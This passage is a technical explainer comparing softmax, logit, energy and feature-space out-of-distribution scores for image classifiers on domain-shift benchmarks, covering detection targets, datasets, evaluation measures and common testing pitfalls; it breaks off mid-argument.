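# Comparing out-of-distribution scores on domain-shift image benchmarks: softmax, logit, energy and feature-space methods

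## What the scores are asked to tell apart

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that differ from its training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and group it with closely related tasks such as anomaly detection and open set recognition. Image classifiers need it because they pick one label from a fixed list for every image, and the list usually has no entry for "none of these". A classifier of elephants and horses will label a picture of a guitar "elephant" or "horse", sometimes with a probability close to 1.

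The usual remedy is to compute a score alongside the label. The score should be high when the image resembles the training images and low when it does not, and the system withholds its answer when the score is too low. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores but disagree about which images a good score should flag, and anyone comparing scores has to decide that first.

### From pixels to a decision

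A classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons of elephants and horses receives each image as a grid of pixel values. Its layers transform this grid until, just before the last layer, it has become a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the *features*. Training arranges these vectors so that elephants tend to land in one region and horses in another. The last layer then computes one weighted sum of the features per class. These sums are the *logits*, which can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total.

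The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Suppose a photographed elephant produces a logit of 4 for "elephant" and 1 for "horse" (these numbers are invented, as are the others in this example). Then e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, so the probabilities come out at 0.95 and 0.05, and the predicted class is "elephant". Only the gap between the logits matters here. Logits of 14 and 11 would give the same 0.95 and 0.05, so softmax discards the overall level, which is one reason to read a score from the logits instead.

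*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as a feature extractor followed by a classification layer and a softmax. A score can use the output of any of these stages. The softmax score is the largest softmax probability. The max-logit, logit-margin and energy scores use the logits, which the classification layer outputs. Feature-space scores compare the image's feature vector with those of the training images. All of these scores are *post-hoc*, meaning that they leave the trained classifier unchanged.

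Someone must set a threshold before a score can be used to reject images. If an image's score is above the threshold, the system returns the predicted class. Otherwise it abstains, and the image goes to a person or a further check. Raising the threshold usually reduces the number of wrong answers, but the system also answers less often. The share of images that score above the threshold is the *coverage*. A system with a very high threshold can have excellent accuracy on the few images it still classifies.

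### New domains and new classes

A *domain* is a source or style of images, such as photographs, sketches, or the pictures from one camera-trap site. Now show the classifier a sketched elephant. It knows the class but has met no sketches. This is *covariate shift*: the distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed, while the rule connecting an image to its right label, P(Y|X), has stayed the same. Next, show it a sketched guitar. Guitars were absent from training, so no label on the list is correct, and this is *semantic shift*. (The sketched guitar also comes from a new domain. A photographed guitar would be a new class in a familiar one.)

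Covariate shift covers much more than changes in drawing style. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. They also include fog thicker than the designers expected and cameras that begin to blur. For medical images, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists changes in imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group.

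How unusual an image looks is a poor guide to whether it shows covariate or semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) compares a dog in a raincoat against a dark background with training pictures of dogs on grass. The dog in the raincoat is an example of covariate shift, because "dog" is still the right label. A fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats is an example of semantic shift, because neither label is right. Yet the fox may well look more like the training dogs than the dog in the raincoat does.

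Yang, Zhou and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y), whereas Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X). The difference hardly matters for the classifiers considered here, since both definitions cover images with no correct label on the list. Inconsistent use of "out-of-distribution" causes more confusion. Tamang and colleagues apply the term to both kinds of shift, while *COOkeD* (2025) reserves it for semantic shift and treats the sketched elephant as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify it. Two papers can therefore both report "OOD detection" even though one counts flagging the sketch as correct and the other counts it as an error.

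Changing the threshold cannot solve this problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose the sketched elephant gets logits of 2 for "elephant" and 1 for "horse", so its softmax score is 0.73 with the correct label. The sketched guitar gets 1.5 and 3.5, so its score is 0.88 with the label "horse". A threshold of 0.8 rejects the elephant and accepts the guitar, a threshold of 0.7 accepts both, and a threshold of 0.9 rejects both. No threshold accepts the elephant and rejects the guitar, because the guitar has the higher score. Whether that ranking is wrong depends on what the detector is for.

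### Three possible targets

**The new-domain target** is to reject everything that did not come from the training distribution. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses this target. It defines a single variable, "in" or "out", and counts both the sketched elephant and the guitar as "out".

Their starting point is something the softmax probability leaves out. A standard classifier's probability for "horse" is conditional on the image being in-distribution, and the rule for conditional probability gives

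p(horse | in, image) = p(horse and in | image) / p(in | image)

Suppose an image has a 0.10 chance of being in-distribution and a 0.09 chance of being both in-distribution and a horse. The classifier outputs the quotient, 0.09/0.10, so it predicts "horse" at 90% even though the image is probably out-of-distribution. A score that tracked the denominator would be low for this image, and Hsu and colleagues look for scores that behave this way.

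The best reason for such strictness comes from safety engineering. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, is made for a stated range of operating conditions. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside that range. Their example is a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The car might read the sign correctly, but its safety case doesn't cover such signs.

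Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, add a medical version of the argument. A covariate shift can hide or distort the cues a diagnosis depends on. If the classifier still outputs the right label, they call it "correctness by coincidence" and want the image flagged anyway. This is persuasive for an ink mark that covers part of a skin lesion, but less so for a clean sketch of an elephant with its trunk and ears in plain view. They grant that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to ones that ruin the task, with no agreed line between them. The safety argument is a stronger reason to flag the clean sketch, because nobody knows how reliable the classifier is on sketches until somebody has measured it. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* notes that flagged images can also be used for further training,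 which widens the range of images the model handles.

**The new-class target** is to reject the guitar and accept the elephant, whether or not they are sketches. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue for this target, which they name in their title, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They write that the primary goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training distribution, and that a detector contradicts this goal if it flags every change of appearance. One of their examples is a system trained on chest X-rays from a single source to detect COVID-19. The system has to handle X-rays from other hospitals and machines, which show the same disease, but a perfect new-domain detector would reject them all.

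Li and colleagues also argue that using a convolutional network's predictions to detect changes in appearance works against how the network was designed and trained. Engineers design these networks, and randomly alter training images, so that predictions stay steady when appearance changes. The argument applies most strongly to scores computed from the network's outputs.

Li and colleagues also criticize this target. Learning to separate elephants from horses doesn't require a classifier to learn what distinguishes a guitar from either, so its features and logits may lack that information. The new-class target also doesn't account for whether predictions on a new domain are correct. Under this target, the system should classify a sketched elephant rather than reject it, even when it labels the elephant "horse".

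**The wrong-answer target** closes that gap by ignoring where an image came from. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) treats "new-class detection" and "failure detection" as separate goals. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) goes further and defines the target entirely by failure, so the system should reject an image if this particular classifier would mislabel it and accept it otherwise. It should always reject guitars, but it should reject elephants, whether sketched or photographed, only when the classifier mislabels them. Rejecting doubtful in-distribution images is studied as selective classification, which Averly and Chao extend to images from new domains and new classes.

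Averly and Chao's best reason for rejecting only the images a classifier gets wrong is that a correct answer is useful wherever the image came from. Their target also removes the need for a general rule on sketches, which the other two camps disagree about. A robust classifier should answer most sketches, and a weak one should reject most of them. Averly and Chao show that the other two targets are special cases of theirs, under conditions that real classifiers don't meet. Their target reduces to the new-domain target if the classifier is always right on images from its training domain and always wrong on shifted ones. It reduces to the new-class target if the classifier is right about every known class in every domain.

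A drawback of the wrong-answer target is that the classifier determines which images should be rejected. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) objects that every model gets its own criteria for rejecting data, and that these may vary widely on the same dataset. Changing the network changes the labels of some images, so detectors attached to different networks are evaluated against different labels. Anthony and colleagues' objection about coincidence also applies here. A two-class classifier that guessed at random on smudged sketches would get about half of them right. The target would label that half as images to answer, but no score could distinguish them from the rest.

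The table sets the targets side by side for five images.

| Image | Classifier's label | New-domain target | New-class target | Wrong-answer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed elephant | elephant (right) | answer | answer | answer |
| Photographed elephant | horse (wrong) | answer | answer | abstain |
| Sketched elephant | elephant (right) | abstain | answer | answer |
| Sketched elephant | horse (wrong) | abstain | answer | abstain |
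| Sketched guitar | horse (wrong) | abstain | abstain | abstain |

All the targets are the same for the easy photograph and the guitar. Any two of them differ on two of the other three images, so even a perfect detector for one target makes mistakes when judged against another.

The choice of target affects both how many images the system answers and how often it is right, as another invented example shows. The system receives 100 photographs, paintings and cartoons, of which the classifier gets 90 right, 100 sketches of elephants and horses, of which it gets 60 right, and 20 sketched guitars. We assume a perfect detector for each target. With the new-domain target, the system answers 100 images and is right on 90% of them, but it answers no sketches. With the new-class target, it answers 200 images and is right on 150, or 75%. With the wrong-answer target, it answers 150 images, all correctly,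 covering 90% of the in-distribution images and 60% of the sketched animals.

So a detector can make no errors at its assigned task and still leave the system giving a wrong answer one time in four, or no answer for any sketch. The second problem is easy to miss in a published comparison. When the test counts every sketch as an image to reject, a scoring method gets a better result by ranking sketches lower, including the 60 that the classifier would have labelled correctly. A hospital whose safety case covers only its own scanners may want to reject every image from other scanners, but a wildlife project that keeps moving its cameras to new sites would lose images that its classifier could have labelled correctly.

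## Building the test and choosing the measures

Comparing scores on a new domain requires images that weren't used to train the classifier, with correct labels to check its predictions against. Most researchers take these images from domain generalization, a field that tries to train classifiers that stay accurate on new domains. Its datasets are already divided into domains that share the same classes.

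### The datasets

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gathered several of these datasets into a test suite called DomainBed. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) compared nine post-hoc scores on five of them, plus SVIRO, a dataset of car interiors. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured on domains left out of training, using a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) trained in the ordinary way. They did not test SVIRO.

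| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | What changes | Accuracy on new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | style | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | photo collection | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 65 | 15,588 | style | 67.5% |
| TerraIncognita | camera sites L38, L43, L46, L100 | 10 | 24,788 | camera location | 47.2% |
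| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | style | 41.2% |
| SVIRO | ten car models | 7 | 25,000 to 30,000 | car interior | – |

The four domains of VLCS are all older photo collections, which differ in how their makers chose and framed the pictures. TerraIncognita consists of camera-trap pictures of wild animals. *SVIRO* (Dias Da Cruz, Wasenmüller and colleagues, 2020) contains computer-rendered views of car rear seats. *Autoencoder Based Inter-Vehicle Generalization for In-Cabin Occupant Classification* (2021) lists its seven classes: an empty seat, an adult, an everyday object such as a bag, and infant and child seats, each either empty or occupied. The table gives a range for the number of images per car because that paper reports 3,000, while *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) reports 2,500.

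The averages cover very different tasks. In the same experiments, the network classified 97.8% of PACS photographs correctly when photographs were the new domain, but only 12.8% of DomainNet's "quickdraw" doodles. Under the wrong-answer target, a good detector should accept nearly all of those photographs and reject most of the doodles. A score that works well on one domain may work poorly on the other, so the comparison needs results for each domain as well as each dataset.

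Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question how realistic some of these datasets are. They point out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. TerraIncognita and SVIRO seem closer to real use, since wildlife projects move their cameras and manufacturers bring out new cars. The datasets are still standard, and Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) tested on the five from DomainBed in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*.

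Other comparisons start from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and use separate shifted test sets. Kim (2025), in *Ultra-Light Test-Time Adaptation for Vision–Language Models*, gives the sizes of four:

- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 newly collected photographs, a mild shift.
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 renditions such as cartoons, in 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch: 50,000 sketches, in all 1,000 classes.
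- ImageNet-A: 7,500 natural photographs in 200 classes, which its makers picked because a ResNet-50 mislabelled them.

ImageNet-C adds artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage to ImageNet's validation images, at five strengths. ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and in odd places, and only some of its classes match ImageNet's. Low accuracy on ImageNet-A partly reflects how its makers chose the images, so it is weak evidence of how a model performs on natural photographs in general.

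### Leaving one domain out

The usual test on a multi-domain dataset holds back one domain and treats it as the new one. With PACS and sketches held back, the procedure that Müller and colleagues follow runs like this:

1. Split the photographs, art and cartoons into training, validation and test images. Train the classifier on the training images.
2. Fit the scores on the same training images. A nearest-neighbour score, for example, needs their stored features. The softmax, max-logit and energy scores need no fitting.
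3. Compute every score on the validation images and set each score's threshold there.
4. Measure the classifier's in-distribution accuracy on the test images.
5. Run the classifier on the sketches, and record for each one its score and whether its label was right.

Then photographs become the held-out domain, and the process repeats until every domain has been held out once. The six datasets have 32 domains in total. Müller and colleagues trained nine classifiers for each held-out domain, 288 in total, and applied nine scores to every classifier.

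If the nearest-neighbour threshold were set on training images, it would reject almost all other images, because each training image is among the stored features and so has a distance of zero. Validation images avoid this problem, but developers also use them to choose the best version of the classifier, so accuracy on them tends to be inflated. Step 4 therefore uses test images.

The *95% threshold* accepts 95% of the in-distribution validation images. With 2,000 images, it is just above the 100th-lowest score. (Müller and colleagues count high scores as unfamiliar, so they cut off the top 5% instead.) Setting the threshold requires no data from the held-out domain, which someone about to deploy a system wouldn't have. Whichever score is used, we know in advance that the system will leave about one in twenty ordinary images unanswered. We don't know what share of sketches it will accept,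 and that share can differ greatly between scores.

The right figure is not 95% for every application. Müller and colleagues also tried aiming for a given accuracy. They used in-distribution data to estimate how the chance of a wrong label depends on the score, then accepted images whose predicted chance of error was no higher than the classifier's ordinary error rate. This works only if the relation between score and error holds in the new domain, and in some domains it did not.

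### The measures and what they leave out

*AUROC* is the probability that a random image from the group to be accepted scores higher than a random image from the group to be rejected. Perfect separation gives 100% and chance gives 50%. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but its meaning depends on how the two groups are chosen.

If the groups are in-distribution images and sketches, a score gets the same AUROC whether the classifier labelled 90% of the sketches correctly or 10%, because the calculation doesn't use the correct labels. That is fine for the new-domain target but close to useless for the wrong-answer target, so Müller and colleagues also split the held-out domain by whether the classifier was right. They compute one AUROC between in-distribution images and wrongly labelled shifted images, which should be 100%, and another between in-distribution images and correctly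 labelled shifted images, which should be 50% or less. A score with 90% on both detects sketches well but may not detect mistakes at all.

The *false positive rate at 95% acceptance* (FPR95) is the share of images that should be rejected but are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the images that should be accepted. Lower is better, but FPR95 describes a single threshold, so two scores could rank in the opposite order at 90% acceptance. Papers also differ in which images they call "positive". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for new-class detection, calls the out-of-distribution images positive, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images flagged when the detector flags 95% of the out-of-distribution ones. Swapping which images are positive leaves AUROC unchanged but generally changes FPR95.

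*Coverage* is the share of images accepted. When the whole held-out domain should be rejected, the coverage of shifted images at the 95% threshold is the same as FPR95, apart from small differences between validation and test images. A paper with the new-domain target marks it "lower is better", while Müller and colleagues mark it "higher is better". They add that coverage alone is uninformative, because a system that accepts everything has 100% coverage.

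*Selective accuracy* is the share of accepted images that the network labels correctly. It has the opposite weakness, since a very strict threshold can push it to 100%. Müller and colleagues report it as two differences. "OOD-gain" is selective accuracy on the held-out domain minus the accuracy there without rejection. "ID-gain" is the same selective accuracy minus the ordinary in-distribution accuracy, so zero means that the accepted sketches are labelled as reliably as ordinary images. The accuracy without rejection limits how large OOD-gain can be. On PACS photographs, the network above was already right 97.8% of the time, so no score could have gained more than 2.2 points.

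The remaining measures cover all thresholds at once. Sort n test images from the highest score to the lowest, and let Eₖ be the number of wrong labels among the top k. Then

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ Eₖ/k

AUGRC = (1/n) Σₖ Eₖ/n

where k runs from 1 to n. *AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the error rate among accepted images over every possible coverage. *AUGRC*, its "generalized" version, divides the accepted errors by all n images instead of by the k accepted ones. Lower is better for both.

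Suppose a classifier misclassifies one of four images, and the images are ranked by confidence. If the misclassified image ranks third, the error rates at the four coverages are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so AURC is 0.146. If it ranks first, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC rises to 0.521, while AUGRC only doubles, from 0.125 to 0.25. AURC is thus very sensitive to a few mistakes at the top of the ranking, where few images have been accepted. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) recounts the case for AUGRC, which is that it tracks the joint probability that the classifier errs and the system accepts the error, and so is closer to what the whole system gets wrong.

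AUGRC also has a simple link to AUROC. Each wrong image adds to AUGRC in proportion to the share of images ranked below it. If a is the classifier's accuracy and e = 1 − a its error rate, a large test set gives

AUGRC = e × [a × (1 − AUROC) + e/2]

where this AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones. For a fixed classifier and test set, AUGRC therefore puts scores in exactly the same order as that AUROC does. AURC may put them in a different order.

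The formula also exposes a problem when the classifiers differ. Even with a perfect ranking, AUGRC is e²/2, so a more accurate classifier can win with a worse score. AURC has the same problem. *Normalised AURC* removes much of it by rescaling:

(AURC − best possible) / (random − best possible)

The best possible value comes from ranking every error last, and a random ranking gives the plain error rate on average. In the four-image case these are 0.0625 and 0.25, so the mislabelled image in third place gives a normalised score of 0.44, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. After normalising, however, a poor classifier with an excellent ranking beats an excellent classifier with a middling one, even if the second would make far fewer mistakes in use. All three areas also average over coverages that nobody would choose, such as answering 2% of the images.

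### One comparison worked through

In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 shifted images, all from classes it knows, and gets 600 right. Each of two scores has its own 95% threshold. Score A accepts 850 images, of which 560 are labeled correctly and 290 incorrectly. Score B accepts 400, of which 360 are labeled correctly and 40 incorrectly.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of shifted images | 85% | 40% |
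| Selective accuracy | 65.9% | 90% |
| Correct answers lost | 40 of 600 | 240 of 600 |
| Wrong answers stopped | 110 of 400 | 360 of 400 |

A paper that reported only selective accuracy would show B ahead by 24 points, while one that reported only coverage would show A ahead by 45. The ranking also depends on the target. B is better under the new-domain target because it accepts fewer shifted images, but A is better under the new-class target, which requires the system to answer all 1,000. Under the wrong-answer target, B makes 280 mistakes and A makes 330 (290 errors accepted and 40 correct answers refused).

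Counting those mistakes equally assumes that they are equally serious. Suppose instead that a wrong answer has penalty w and an abstention has penalty r, whether the withheld label was right or wrong, since a person has to look at the image either way. A's total penalty is then 290w + 150r, and B's is 40w + 600r. B's is lower when 250w exceeds 450r, that is, when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.8 times the penalty for an abstention.

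Two other options need no score. Answering everything gives a loss of 400w, and refusing the whole domain gives a loss of 1,000r. Including these options narrows the range in which each score is worth using.

| Cost of one wrong answer | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| less than 1.36 abstentions | answer everything |
| 1.36 to 1.8 abstentions | score A |
| 1.8 to 10 abstentions | score B |
| more than 10 abstentions | refuse the whole domain |

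A is the best choice only in a narrow range of cases. If correcting a wrong label takes about as long as labelling the image by hand, the system may as well label every image. If a wrong answer could harm a patient, even B's 40 errors may be too many, and a respectable selective accuracy of 90% would not justify using it.

These losses cover only the shifted images. At the 95% threshold, both scores also reject about 50 of every 1,000 in-distribution images, but one score might reject mostly images that the classifier had mislabelled, while the other rejects more that it had labelled correctly. A fair report therefore counts the correct answers lost on both the in-distribution test images and the new domain.

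### How a test goes wrong

**Tuning on the held-out domain** is probably the easiest mistake to make. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing training settings such as the learning rate. The first picks the settings with the best accuracy on validation images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the domains left out. The third, the "oracle" rule, uses accuracy on the test domain itself. They allow this rule only for comparison and limit it to 20 tries per training method.

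With ordinary training, the oracle rule raised accuracy on TerraIncognita from 47.2% to 52.7%. Across all seven DomainBed datasets, it raised the average from 67.0% to 68.9%. Under the training-domain rule, the nine training methods differed by at most 1.7 points on that average, so selecting models with test-domain data raised accuracy more than switching from the worst method to the best.

Scores have settings too, such as the number of neighbours to compare. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier papers chose them on the test images. Their own benchmark has separate validation images, and its out-of-distribution validation classes do not appear in the test. Müller and colleagues mostly kept the standard settings from the literature.

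Signs of this mistake are that the best settings change with every held-out domain, or that a gain shrinks when several domains must share the same settings. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested for the second sign on NICO++, a photo dataset whose domains are backgrounds and conditions such as grass, water and dim light. On one set of three domains, the oracle rule's advantage was 0.49 points when each domain could have its own settings and 0.10 points when all three had to share. On another set, the advantage fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points, so sharing settings reduces the leak but does not eliminate it.

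**Pretraining may already have included the held-out style.** Most of these classifiers start from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet, which is full of photographs, so leaving photographs out of PACS doesn't make them new to the network. Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by training two versions of a pretrained ResNet-50. They froze the features and trained only the last layer in one, and trained the whole network in the other.

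If a classifier's success on the new domain came from the training domains, training the whole network should give higher accuracy than freezing its pretrained weights. On PACS sketches, full training raised accuracy from 45.9% to 77.1%. But the frozen network was slightly more accurate on PACS photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) and more accurate on average on OfficeHome (67.9% against 65.5%). When the researchers switched to a network pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2), full training was more accurate on OfficeHome (57.3% against 43.4%). They recommend pretraining without labels or training from scratch.

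Frozen features that match or beat full training are thus a warning sign. A score's failure to flag held-out photographs is then probably weak evidence against it, because the network already saw photographs in pretraining. Pretraining on web-scale data makes this problem harder to avoid. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web, has seen many sketches, cartoons and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes training CLIP models on subsets of web data restricted to natural images or to renditions, and attributes a significant part of CLIP's performance on new styles to examples of those styles in its training data.

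**In any test of new-class detection, the "unknown" set can contain known classes.** Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly use as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. An ImageNet class appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 4.9% from OpenImage-O. Some of the overlap comes from related labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is incidental, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky".

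The contamination adds noise and also penalises better classifiers. One picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contains oranges, which are. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the test counted a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the test counted the image as correctly rejected.

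When a test set of unknowns contains images of known classes, the false positive rate typically stays above some floor. On Species, a detector that made no mistakes on true unknowns but accepted 95% of the known-class images would still have an FPR95 of about 54%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of one strong detector's "false positives" on Species contained a known class. Removing such images lowered the rates of both detectors they compared, but it helped the Mahalanobis score more than the softmax score, so the contamination had also distorted the gap between them. They built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand.

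Multi-domain tests need the same care. Müller and colleagues add unknown classes to PACS from DomainNet, matching style to style, so the sketch test receives sketches of alarm clocks and apples. The unknown classes also include bicycles, but a bicycle in a painting may well have a rider, and "person" is a PACS class, so an image labelled unknown may contain a known class. The match is looser for TerraIncognita, whose images come from camera traps, because the unknown animals are elephants, giraffes and horses from PACS photographs. A score could reject these because they look like ordinary photographs, even if it cannot detect new animals. Adding ordinary photographs of known animals would show whether the score rejects those as well.

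**Comparing scores at different coverages** confuses how well a score ranks images with how many it accepts. A sign of this mistake is a results table in which the score with the highest selective accuracy also has the lowest coverage, as with score B above. If someone raised A's threshold until it accepted only 400 images, and 370 of those were classified correctly, A would be the better ranking, and B's apparent lead would have come only from its stricter threshold.

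Müller and colleagues found something similar in real scores. Max-logit and ViM trade accuracy against coverage in much the same way on PACS and TerraIncognita, but ViM rejects more images at the 95% threshold, so its coverage is lower. Comparing them at that threshold is still useful because it shows what would happen to someone who set the threshold without seeing the new domain. To find out which score ranks better, one has to compare them at equal coverage or plot selective accuracy against coverage for both. Matching coverage takes only unlabelled images from the new domain, so a wildlife project could do it with a week of pictures from a new camera.

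## Computing softmax, logit and energy scores

The simplest scores use only the classifier's output for the image being scored. The symbols z₁, …, z_K denote its K logits, one per class, from largest to smallest, so z₁ belongs to the predicted class and z₂ to the runner-up. Four scores can each be written in one line, where "log" means the natural logarithm.

| Score | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
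| Softmax (MSP) | exp(z₁) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | class probabilities |
| Logit margin (RLog) | z₁ − z₂ | class probabilities or logits |
| Max-logit | z₁ | logits |
| Energy | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | logits |

Like the other three scores, the margin needs no fitting. If a service returns class probabilities but not logits, the softmax score is the largest probability, and the margin can be computed from the top two, since log(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂. Max-logit and energy cannot be recovered from the probabilities, because different sets of logits can produce the same ones.

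### Where the four scores come from

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the softmax score to detect both images that the classifier mislabels and images from a different distribution. They warned against reading the score as the probability that the classifier is right. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average softmax score of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the images that their classifier got wrong still averaged 80%. Although these values were misleading as probabilities, the score still ranked images usefully, which is all that detection requires. The CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got right scored higher still, with an AUROC of 93% for separating right from wrong answers.

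Max-logit was proposed because the softmax score can be low for familiar images when a network has many similar classes. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, so a clear photograph of a dog may split its probability among several of them and get a low score, even though the training data contain many dogs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore used the largest logit without normalising it. With a network trained on 365 types of scene, this raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. About half of that gain came from one set of computer-generated blobs, and on real photographs of unseen scene types the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes look quite different from one another, the gain was 0.14 points. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, later adopted max-logit for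 recognising unseen classes.

The margin is older than either, and Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, trace it to a 1989 handwriting recogniser that used it to reject doubtful characters. They revived it for deep networks. Their example has four classes, each a cluster of points in a plane, arranged around the origin. When the system has to reject a fifth of the points, the softmax score mostly rejects those near the origin, where all four classes are plausible. The margin rejects points all along the boundaries between neighbouring classes, where a small change in the input could change the label.

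The margin ignores all but the two largest logits. Images with logits (3, 2, −5, −5, −5) and (3, 2, 2, 2, 2) both have a margin of 1, but their softmax scores are 0.73 and 0.40, because the last three classes get almost no probability in the first image and about 0.15 each in the second.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score. It defines energy with a minus sign, so low energy means a familiar input, but the score here has the sign reversed. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) describes the energy score as essentially a smooth version of max-logit. The score is never below the largest logit and never more than log K above it, reaching that upper limit when all the logits are equal.

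### What the softmax discards

Taking the logarithm of the softmax score ties three of the scores together:

log(MSP) = log[exp(z₁) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)] = z₁ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = max-logit − energy score

The energy score equals the max-logit plus −log(MSP), where MSP is the softmax score. The added term is 0.01 when the MSP is 0.99 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. Max-logit and energy are therefore nearly equal for images the classifier labels confidently, and can differ substantially only for ambiguous ones.

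Adding a constant c to every logit of an image leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged because the factor e^c cancels, which is why the earlier logits of 4 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14 and 11. The margin also stays the same, but max-logit and energy both rise by c. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, call this an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits, since the shift doesn't affect the classifier's answer.

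Four invented images for a three-class classifier show the effect.

| Logits | Softmax | Margin | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 8 | 10 | 10.00 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 8 | 5 | 5.00 |
| (6, 5.9, 5.8) | 0.37 | 0.1 | 6 | 7.00 |
| (6.5, 0, 0) | 0.997 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.50 |

The second image's logits are the first's with 5 subtracted from each. The softmax and margin scores are the same for both images, but the energy scores are 10 and 5. If unfamiliar images tend to produce low logits for every class, this will show in the energy score but not in the softmax score.

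The advantage reverses on the third and fourth images. The third has strong evidence for all three classes and almost no preference among them. Energy ranks it as more familiar than the fourth (7.00 against 6.50), while softmax and margin place it far below. Max-logit gives the same order as softmax here, but only because of these particular logits. If the third image had logits of (7, 6.9, 6.8), max-logit would rank it above the fourth.

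Energy measures the total evidence for the known classes, while softmax measures how strongly that evidence favours one of them. An image that resembles three known classes equally is familiar but hard to label. Under the new-class target, the system should label it rather than reject it, so energy gives the better ranking. Softmax and margin rank the image last, which is better under the wrong-answer target because classifiers tend to mislabel such images.

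### The case for energy and the case for softmax

Liu and colleagues make their case with two images scored by a network trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax scores were 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for an image from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, too close for any practical threshold to separate. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity above, the SVHN image's max-logit must have been about 7.10, so max-logit separates the pair just as well. The example therefore supports keeping the level of the logits, but not energy in particular.

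The pair is not typical of the whole collection either. Over all the SVHN images, softmax had a slightly higher AUROC than energy (91.9% against 91.0%), but energy accepted fewer house numbers at the 95% threshold (35.6% against 48.5%). Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, energy reduced the share accepted at that threshold from 51.0% to 33.0% and raised AUROC by one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. Most of energy's benefit on this network was therefore near the commonly used threshold.

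Liu and colleagues also offer two theoretical arguments. One is that log(MSP) equals the max-logit minus the energy score, and both tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels part of the useful signal.

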